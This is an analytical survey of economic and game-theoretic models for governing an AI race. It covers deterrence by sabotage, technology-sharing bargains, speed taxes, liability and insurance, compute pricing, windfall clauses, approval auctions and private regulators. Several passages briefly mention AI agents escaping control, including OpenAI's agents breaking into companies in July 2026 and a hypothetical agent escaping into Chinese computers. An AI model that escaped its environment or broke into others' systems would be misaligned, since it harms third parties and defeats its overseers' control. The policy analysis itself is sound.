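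In the table, retaliation is an empty threat because the leader loses more by carrying it out than by holding back. Real leaders might retaliate anyway. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also describe a risky alternative to MAIM in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation. If China believed the commitment, it would not interfere with an American bid.

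Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack, since the prospect of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who would carry it out. This answers the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but not the objection that the victim might retaliate. Anonymous attacks would make retaliation less likely, but they would also undermine the plan to use small attacks as warnings, because the leader would not know who had sent them.

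Better cybersecurity could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if cyberattacks no longer worked, states could sabotage rival AI projects only with missiles. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and cybersecurity below the strictest level. However, weak security would also help thieves.

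Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. Together these estimates give a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, so a serious attempt at deterrence could fail about two-thirds as often as it succeeded. These estimates are one researcher's judgements.

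Other researchers would rather remove the reasons for attacking. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centres. His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise resilience over winning or restricting the AI race.

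*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that tries to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage against it. The rival sees the leader's signal, then decides whether to attack. If, for example, the rival would lose 6 by attacking and 14 by being dominated, it attacks when it puts the chance of domination above 43 per cent. A signal can lower that estimate only if a leader that meant to dominate would be less willing to send it than one that did not. Delaney mentions that the United States could build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that any promise would bind a country once it was dominant.

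### Sabotage as routine

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to make sabotage unnecessary. Root finds a worse equilibrium in a model of the United States and China. The first version is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means sabotaging the other country. In equilibrium both countries do so, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The sabotage does not deter the other country, because each country is sabotaged even if it does not sabotage the other.

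MIRI describes a similar pattern in tabletop exercises. Players representing the two countries commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A few sessions of role-play are weak evidence about governments, but the results fit Root's equilibrium better than they fit MAIM.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation. The other two additions can cancel that benefit, as an example with different numbers from Root's shows. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone, the grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. If a wonder weapon raises the payoff from defecting alone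 to 9, δ must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each round that a pre-emptive strike ends the game, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to an effective 0.63, and cooperation fails.

In Root's last version, cumulative dangers such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AI to more countries could make cooperation on non-proliferation possible. In the example, suppose every outcome except mutual cooperation creates a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 7. The game then becomes a stag hunt. Defecting alone is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but a country whose rival defects still does better by defecting (−6) than by cooperating (−7).

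### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for holding back. In the draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader offers technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI over many periods. Research has a fixed cost and may lead to a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, or to a failure, which harms both states. Any new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

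Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to competing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

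The bargain is stable only if both states prefer it to a race. In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. The bargain is then stable only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

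The leader gains 0.45 a period for ever by withholding one discovery, or about 8.6 in present value. If the laggard is very far behind, the race that follows lowers the leader's payoff by only about 6.4, because of the laggard's failures and its slightly faster progress. The leader therefore stops sharing unless it also fears defeat, which would leave it worse off by 5 a period, or about 100 in present value. High stakes can make this bargain easier, because if the penalty for losing falls from 4 a period to 1, that fear is too small and the leader won't share at any gap.

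The benefit of ordinary discoveries matters as well.

| Benefit of ordinary discoveries | When the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Small | When the gap is large enough |
| Medium | Only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, if at all |
| Large | Never |

Sharing technology is sometimes a better way than paying cash for a leader to persuade a laggard not to race. If the leader pays in cash, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a breach. In other cases, only cash works.

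Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard that does research in secret may cause a failure that reveals the research, and the small chance of winning may not be worth it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a transfer at fixed intervals. That deal may collapse through bad luck if the leader makes no discoveries for a while and has nothing left to share.

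Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The original American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Military alliances explain part of this success. Some studies have also found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

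AI would be harder to divide into a safe part and a dangerous part. MIRI notes that frontier models improve broadly, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Unlike the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues studied, the bargain also leaves the leader free to build transformative AI, so it reduces the number of dangerous projects from two to one and requires the laggard to accept that its rival will win.

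### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than this. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after a September summit in Washington, the two governments promised to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They scheduled talks on AI for November and planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two presidents had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

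An incident channel could prevent a mistaken attack. If an American AI agent escaped into Chinese computers, the US government could explain what had happened before China took it for a hostile act. In the MAIM example, an explanation that lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of a bid for AI dominance from 10 to 5 per cent would stop it from attacking. But the channel does not limit what either country builds.

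The presidents also speak differently about the danger of AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that Trump turned down calls for cooperation despite the progress at the summit. If American policy reflects a belief that the risk is small, the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma or prefers to race, and proof that China had paused would not persuade it to pause too.

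## Taxes, liability, compute prices and shared prizes

A government that can't reach an agreement with a rival state can still change how much its own developers gain from moving fast. If carelessness costs a developer enough, it will choose more safety out of self-interest, without needing to trust its rivals. But the government has to tie that cost to something it can measure.

### A tax on speed

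A corrective tax charges people for the harm their actions cause to others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers each have 100 at stake and everyone else together has 700. Each time a developer speeds up by one step, the risk of a disaster that would destroy all of this rises by one percentage point. That step creates an expected loss of 1 for the developer and 10 for everyone, including the developer. A tax of 9 per step makes the developer take the whole loss into account.

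This tax is too low if moving faster also raises a developer's chance of winning at its rivals' expense. Suppose a step gains the developer 4 by bringing profits forward and another 7 by raising its chance of winning. The 4 is new value, but the 7 comes out of the rivals' expected profits, so the step is worth 4 − 10 = −6 to society. After paying the tax, the developer still gains 4 + 7 − 1 − 9 = 1, so it takes the step. The right tax is 9 + 7 = 16. At that rate, the developer would still take the step if it created 12 in new value instead of 4, which exceeds the expected harm of 10.

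The contest can account for most of the tax. By the formulas in Gan's model, the pace that is best for three developers jointly would require a tax of about 2.7 per cent of a developer's expected payoff for each month it saves, and 2.5 percentage points of that would only offset the contest. The tax should be lower if earlier AI brings customers benefits that developers can't charge for, as it may. If a step gave customers such benefits worth 3, the tax in the example should be 13 instead of 16.

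To set the tax, a regulator must know how much risk a step adds, how much other people would lose and how much of the prize changes hands. Estimates of the risk differ enormously. If a step added only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the harm to others would be 0.9 and the right tax would be 7.9. A tenfold error in the risk changes the tax by only about half, because the part of the tax that offsets the contest stays the same.

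Regulators cannot observe a "step of speed" directly, so they would have to tax something related to it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions electricity, carbon emissions, computing operations and tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. The paper's goal is to make AI more efficient, which does not necessarily make it safer. A developer that trained the same model with half the computation would halve its tax on computing operations, but the model would be just as dangerous.

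Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that utilities already meter electricity, but that it is hard to say which electricity use counts as AI-related. A search engine, for example, produces data that companies later use to train models. A tax on electricity use would encourage companies to use less, and a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage steadier demand. Either tax would also give them a reason to move their computing abroad, without giving them a reason to test models more carefully.

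Taxes are practical because companies and governments already have the staff and procedures to collect and audit them, and because the US Congress can pass tax laws through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A one-time tax can share out the gains from AI, but it does little to slow development, because going faster costs a developer no more than before.

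### Liability and insurance

A government could instead make a developer pay for the harm after it causes a disaster. In the example, the developer would owe 200 to its two rivals and 700 to everyone else. Each percentage point of risk would then cost it an expected 9 in damages, on top of the 1 it would lose itself. In principle this has the same effect as the tax of 9. The government doesn't have to estimate the risk beforehand, but a court has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Damages would have to be 1,600 to offset the contest as well, which is much more than the harm done.

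Under liability, a developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks a step adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk will expect to pay 0.9 in damages, while under the tax it would owe 9 whatever it believed. Liability therefore has the least effect on the developers that are most confident in their own safety.

Even a developer that estimates the risk correctly will ignore damages it can't pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose the disaster destroys the developer's 100 and leaves it with other assets of 50. Each percentage point of risk then adds 1.5 to its expected loss, instead of the 10 it would add if the developer could pay in full. For a company with 400 in other businesses, the figure would be 5, so liability restrains a large conglomerate more than a firm that only develops AI. If the disaster killed everyone, the threat of damages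 would add no deterrent, because nobody would be left to sue.

Partial liability could still make joint restraint possible. In the main example of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms facing an effective hazard of 0.3 could only race. They could also pace if each owed damages worth two-thirds of its business and had to pay them from assets that survived the disaster.

Requiring insurance is one way to address the problem of judgment-proof firms. An insurer that covered the 900 in damages and could see the developer's speed would raise its premium by 9 for each step. The premium would then work like the tax, with the insurer estimating the risk. An insurer that couldn't see the developer's speed would have to charge the same premium at any speed. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because the insurer would pay for its accidents, a problem economists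 call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers reduce harm when their efforts to control risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect customers, require certain practices as a condition of coverage, leave customers to bear part of any loss, and pay for safety research. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced coverage to win customers or have encouraged box-ticking.

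The article therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few large developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, using a single specialised insurer that they would ideally own jointly. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone, since it would still be carrying its own risk. The author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The proposal addresses the temptation to undercut competitors, but even this insurer would have limited capital. It would also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim afterwards.

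The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been disasters. Suppose there are ten such near misses for every disaster, so a step that adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster adds ten to the chance of a near miss. Damages of 90 per near miss would then cost the developer an expected 9, and a company worth 100 could pay them. With only two near misses per disaster, damages would have to be 450 to keep the same expected cost, which is more than the company could pay.

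A court would therefore have to know how often near misses turn into disasters, but there is no record of AI disasters to estimate this from. Heavy damages would also encourage developers to hide near misses. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 could have sued, but a dangerous failure inside a developer's own laboratory may have no victim to report it.

### The price of computing power

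A tax on computing operations makes safety research more expensive as well as speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when this would make developers safer overall. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety. If it uses Xₚ for performance and Xₛ for safety, it achieves

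performance p = B × Xₚ^β

safety s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

Here s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means a 20 per cent risk of one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1 per cent, s falls by about θ per cent.

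Suppose the price rises so much that the developer cuts both uses to a quarter. Its safety is then multiplied by (1/4)^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and s starting at 4, the result depends on θ:

| θ | New value of s | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |

At θ = 2, the developer does less safety work, but its system is safer because it is so much less capable. At θ = 0.5, the loss of safety work outweighs the drop in capability. Jensen and colleagues find that with identical developers, more expensive computing power raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this inequality, but its derivation and graphs support the version here.) When the condition holds, falling chip prices would make development more dangerous even if the developers' goals stayed the same.

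A regulator can observe the price of computing power and change it with a tax or subsidy. The regulator would also need to know θ, α and β, but there is little evidence on them. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow. That finding concerned chatbots, and the effort needed to control a system that could outwit its developers might grow much faster.

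A government can also influence the race by setting different compute prices for different developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk as low as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can use its subsidized compute for safety. This works only if the developer has no other reason to hurry. It would also hand the technology to a single company, and a subsidy too small to stop rivals from competing can increase the risk.

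Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer is reliably the right choice only under narrow conditions. Suppose two developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the disagreement is large enough, it is better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard. If the disagreement is moderate, or if the loser can also cause a disaster, subsidising that developer can be the worse choice.

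When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the one that fears it less. If a subsidy puts the more careful developer ahead, its careless rival may cut safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this. A subsidy to the careless developer gives it a lead that lets it slow down, and the careful one won't cut many corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, and have not proved them in general.

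To use such subsidies, a government would have to know what each developer really believes about safety, and every developer would claim to be the careful one to get cheaper computing power. A discount only for safety research would avoid this problem, but the government would have to check what each developer used its chips for, since the same chips can also do other work.

### Sharing the prize

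A rule could also reduce the temptation to race by making it matter less who wins, which corresponds to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a windfall clause to that model. Under such a clause, developers promise that whichever of them earns extremely large profits from AI will give a set share to good causes.

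Let τ be the share of the prize that the developers pledge. Let d be how bad a developer considers the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The prize is then worth 1 − τd to the winner, and enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The table applies this to two developers that will know each other's capabilities when they race, with μ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and d = 0.2.

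| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The developers gain by promising to give the money away, because the pledge makes the prize more likely to survive. Two developers would pledge everything if d were below 0.42. With five developers, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to 0.67. They would then pledge everything even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money to those causes.

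A developer that already knows it is ahead may also agree to pledge part of the prize. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6, pledging 45 per cent of the prize would lead it to take full precautions and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.91. But a leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would only lose by pledging.

These results treat each developer's capability as given. But a company that had promised away its whole prize would struggle to raise money, and companies that hadn't signed might overtake it. Bova and colleagues make the clause a threshold pledge that every competitor must sign, but if one refuses, the others may not abandon the pledge.

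The harder problem is getting the winner to keep its promise after the race. Bova and colleagues find that developers would seldom want to leave the clause while they are still competing. But once the winner has its prize, the clause can no longer affect the race. With everything pledged and d at 0.2, the winner gets 1 by breaking its promise and 0.8 by keeping it. Keeping the promise is therefore not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium unless someone can enforce it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, their enmity stays at 0.5 and they race as before. Even a court with full authority would have to measure which profits came from AI, and a company could hide them in other businesses or take its winnings as power instead of money.

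Cross-holdings, in which developers own shares in one another, would transfer part of the prize before anyone wins it. Suppose the two developers in the table exchange a fifth of their shares, and all their payoffs go to shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A developer's owners then get 0.9 if it wins and 0.6 if its rival does, instead of 1 and 0.5. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the risk falls from 23 to 16 per cent. The two payoffs still add up to 1.5, so neither developer's owners give anything away.

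A regulator can check who owns shares more easily than it can trace profits. But shares change behaviour only if managers act for the owners, and they don't reduce hostility that comes from ideology or national rivalry. A winner strong enough to defy the courts could also ignore its shareholders. Companies that own shares in one another also have less reason to compete on price, which would worry antitrust authorities. Faivre and Cen cite a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that would transfer shares in AI companies to the public. A public fund that owned part of every developer would gain nothing when one took the prize from another, but this would slow the race only if the fund had some influence over the developers' decisions.

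### An auction for approval

Instead of weakening the contest, a regulator could set up another one that developers win by being safe. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose these rules:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, such as a score on safety tests, and a bonus for models that do better. The bonus could be a tax credit or faster approval.
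2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model.
3. The regulator bars any model below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Developers may release both models in a pair, but only the more compliant one earns the bonus.

This is an all-pay auction, meaning that everyone pays its bid, including the losers. The bid is the money a developer spends on compliance, which it can't recover. Under a simple minimum standard, a developer would spend exactly the cost of meeting the standard, c. In the auction, a developer that values the bonus at v spends

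c + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(v) is the chance that a randomly chosen competitor values the bonus at less than v. Developers that value the bonus more spend more, so F(v) is also the chance of winning it.

For example, if every developer takes part and their values for the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, F(v) is 2v and the formula becomes c + v². If meeting the minimum costs 0.25, a developer that values the bonus at 0.3 spends 0.34. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the bonus is worth 0.18 to it on average. It spends half of that on extra compliance and keeps the other half as profit.

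Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent and participation by up to 15 per cent, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these gains from assumed values for deployment and the bonus, and no regulator has tried the scheme. Safety also need not rise in proportion to spending. The comparison favours the auction because only the auction offers a bonus, and it doesn't show that an auction would do better than spending the same money on inspectors or safety research.

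The regulator has to rank every model on a single scale, and its tests must use data similar to the developers' own. Spending more must also reliably raise a model's score. Bornstein and colleagues tested this on programs that classify faces by gender. When they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. No comparable scale exists for the risk of losing control of a powerful system. The auction also governs only the release of models, so it would not have covered the agents that OpenAI was testing when they escaped in July 2026.

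### Providers and the firms that build on them

Many companies build products on a model that another company provides, so a regulator has to decide which of them to hold responsible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. When a product makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice, the firm that sells the product suffers the loss.

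The provider may do too little safety training because it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose the training costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of five firms. If bargaining gives the provider 40 per cent of the benefit, it would receive only 20, so it doesn't do the training, even though the training would be worth 50 to the firms in total. Together they would be willing to pay for it, but each bargains separately. With ten such firms, the provider would receive 40 and go ahead.

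A competing firm has a stronger incentive to spend on safety, because fewer accidents lower its costs and let it take customers from other firms. In Tsoy's model, the substitutability of goods ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect substitutes). With five firms and substitutability of 0.5, a firm that reduces its own accident costs gains 2.3 times as much as the industry does, because the other firms lose business. Firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

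Whether they spend too much for society depends partly on how easily customers can substitute one firm's goods for another's. When the total benefit includes customers' gains from cheaper products, the firm's gain is 7 per cent smaller than that total. If the goods are closer substitutes, at 0.8, the firm's gain is 18 per cent larger than the total. Neither figure includes the direct harm that accidents do to customers, which would justify more safety spending.

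A minimum standard for the provider's model may not make the final products safer. If the provider does more safety training, each firm does less, and the total stays the same until the firms have stopped their own safety training. A moderate standard can still save money, because one provider's work replaces the same work at many firms. To make the products safer, the standard has to exceed the level that firms would reach by themselves, or apply to the products directly. But if the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

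Fines for accidents would also increase safety training but lower profits. A subsidy works best when it goes to whoever does the last part of the training, which is the firms if they are still adding to the provider's work and the provider otherwise.

The regulator must measure how much effective safety training a model has had to enforce a standard on the provider, and how often each product causes accidents to enforce a standard on products. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can measure these perfectly, which is more plausible for common mistakes, where it can count thousands of cases, than for rare ones. Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

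## Evolutionary models of regulation, and experiments with people and language models

Most of the models so far assume that developers calculate their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. A developer that doesn't know the risk of disaster or the value of the prize can't do this calculation, and may copy whatever has worked for others. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread among players who learn in this way, rather than which behaviours a perfect reasoner would choose.

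### Copying what works

In the usual version, a developer occasionally compares its payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of another developer picked at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β is the strength of imitation. If β is 0, the developer in effect tosses a coin. If β is large, it almost always copies a more successful developer and almost never copies a less successful one. At β = 0.1, a developer that earns 20 less than the other copies it 88 per cent of the time, and one that earns 20 more copies it 12 per cent of the time.

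Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random. If this is rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next one appears. Researchers calculate how likely each takeover is, and from that the share of time the population spends with each strategy. When only two strategies compete in a large population, the risk-dominant one usually prevails, meaning the one with the higher average payoff when half the population uses each. In a stag hunt, players who copy each other therefore usually end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

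The method suits choices that many companies make often and whose results they can see, such as how long to test a chatbot. It suits frontier AI less well, because there are only a few leading developers and no one could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

### The idealised race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a race between two developers drawn from a population of 100. In each round, a developer takes one step if it develops safely, at a cost of 1, or s steps if it develops unsafely, at no cost. The two share a market income of 4 a round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p_r, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. If inspectors detect unsafe development, the developer earns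 no market income that round.

In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a round, so the market income hardly matters. With s at 1.5, a developer's average payoff per round is approximately:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 150(1 − p_r) | 75(1 − p_r) |

An unsafe winner can earn 150 a round instead of 100 because it finishes in two-thirds of the time.

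If everyone is safe, each developer gets 50, and if everyone is unsafe, each gets 75(1 − p_r), so developers as a group do better by being safe when p_r is above 33 per cent. But when half of them are safe and half unsafe, the safe ones average 25 and the unsafe ones 112.5(1 − p_r), so safety spreads only when p_r is above 78 per cent. In general, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe development spreads although everyone would do better if all were safe. At a risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers earn 20 more than safe ones in an evenly divided population, so other developers tend to copy them. Once all developers are unsafe, each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would earn if all were safe. At risks above the dilemma zone, developers become safe without regulation. At risks below it, in the innovation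 zone, unsafe development spreads and gives developers a higher average payoff than safe development would, so a rule that forced them to be safe would slow development when speed is beneficial.

In the dilemma zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 per cent. In the stag hunt, copying leads developers to the unsafe equilibrium.

The zone grows with the number of competitors, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

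| Extra speed from being unsafe | Group does better by being safe above | Safety spreads above, two developers | Safety spreads above, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 72% | 93% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% | 96% |

In a very long race, the prize is worth little per round and market income matters most. Suppose developers are either always safe or always unsafe, and nobody monitors them. With s at 1.5, the group does better by being safe when the risk is above 50 per cent, but safety spreads only when it is above 64 per cent. If inspectors detect unsafe development half the time, safety spreads at any risk, even though the group would do better by being unsafe when the risk is below 33 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should know how long the race will be before intervening, and that in a long race it may need to encourage risk-taking.

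That conclusion depends on measuring the benefit to society by the developers' average payoff per round. In the short race, two developers share the same prize whether they finish in 100 rounds or 67. If the measure were their total payoff, they would do better by being safe at any risk above about 1 per cent. Averaging by round makes sense if developers move straight on to another equally valuable race, but not if the prize is a single breakthrough such as superintelligence.

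The model's measure of social welfare also counts only the developers. If each disaster did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the lower boundary at s = 1.5 would fall from 33 to 3.3 per cent. The innovation zone therefore plausibly describes ordinary products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, but it gives little reason to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Punishing only broken promises

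A regulator that punishes all unsafe development needs to know which zone the race is in. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race, each of two developers may promise to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. A developer that refuses can be unsafe without penalty. If a developer breaks a binding promise, its rival or an outside institution slows it down.

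The strategy that makes this work is to promise, be safe with anyone else who promises, be unsafe with anyone who refuses, and punish cheats. Two developers that use it get 50 each. When one of them meets a refuser, both are unsafe and each gets 75(1 − p_r), the same as when two refusers meet. A refuser therefore gains no advantage over a developer that promises. If we ignore the small cost of making promises, promising gives a higher payoff when 50 is more than 75(1 − p_r), which means the risk p_r is above 33 per cent. The group also does better by being safe above this same threshold.

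At a risk of 60 per cent, two developers that promise get 50 each, while those that refuse get 30. At 20 per cent, two that promise still get 50 each, but those that refuse get 60, so refusal spreads and nobody suppresses useful speed. Neither the regulator nor the developers need to know the risk, because developers copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

The punishment has to hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. In one set of simulations, punishment cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, and cheating practically disappeared. When punishing stopped the punisher completely, some cheats survived. An outside institution can punish cheats without slowing anyone else, and Han and colleagues found similar results with this arrangement.

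The scheme works less well when a refusal harms people outside the agreement. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, developers facing a 20 per cent risk will still refuse to promise, although society would want them to be safe. The simulations also match developers in pairs, whereas in a larger group one refusal could release all the others, as it can under Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals.

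### Regulators that compete for customers

Governments may also lack the expertise to judge whether a developer is being safe. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments create a market for that expertise. A government would set the required outcomes, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. Unlike in self-regulation, the government would choose the outcomes.

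Hadfield and Clark's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) acknowledges that the approach won't always work, but urges governments to adopt it as one of their tools. It notes that Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, called for a market in companies that test AI.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the idealised race to examine whether government payments could prevent this. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods, at a cost of 1. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a poor one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe, and a regulator slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe company.

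The government can't tell good regulators from poor ones directly, so it pays them according to what happens. One possibility is a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. The other, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from one that fails to catch unsafe companies. This gives regulators the following payoffs:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
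|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most important case is the last row, where companies become safe whenever they face a good regulator. That regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe. The vigilant incentive pays a good regulator 1.2 for deterring companies, which more than covers its cost of 1, while a poor regulator loses the payment because it lets unsafe companies through.

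When s is 1.5, the paper's payoffs imply that a good regulator lowers the risk threshold above which safety spreads, from 78 per cent to about 40 per cent. The lower threshold is close to 33 per cent, the level of risk above which developers as a group do better by being safe. A regulator that caught 90 per cent of unsafe companies would make safety spread at any level of risk, including in the innovation zone.

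Vigilant incentives don't keep every regulator good. Once companies are safe by habit, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so regulators cut their spending and unsafe development can return. In the innovation zone, where companies are often unsafe even under a good regulator, good regulators make a loss and tend to leave companies alone. Bova and colleagues consider this restraint an advantage over a government regulator, which in their model works better in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful speed outside it.

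That comparison is biased towards the market, because the model's government regulator always inspects equally hard, while a real one could inspect less where the risk was low. The market's advantage also shrinks when AI endangers outsiders, because preventing harm then matters more than preserving useful speed. The government can take back a payment only if it discovers what the private regulator missed, so it still needs expertise of its own.

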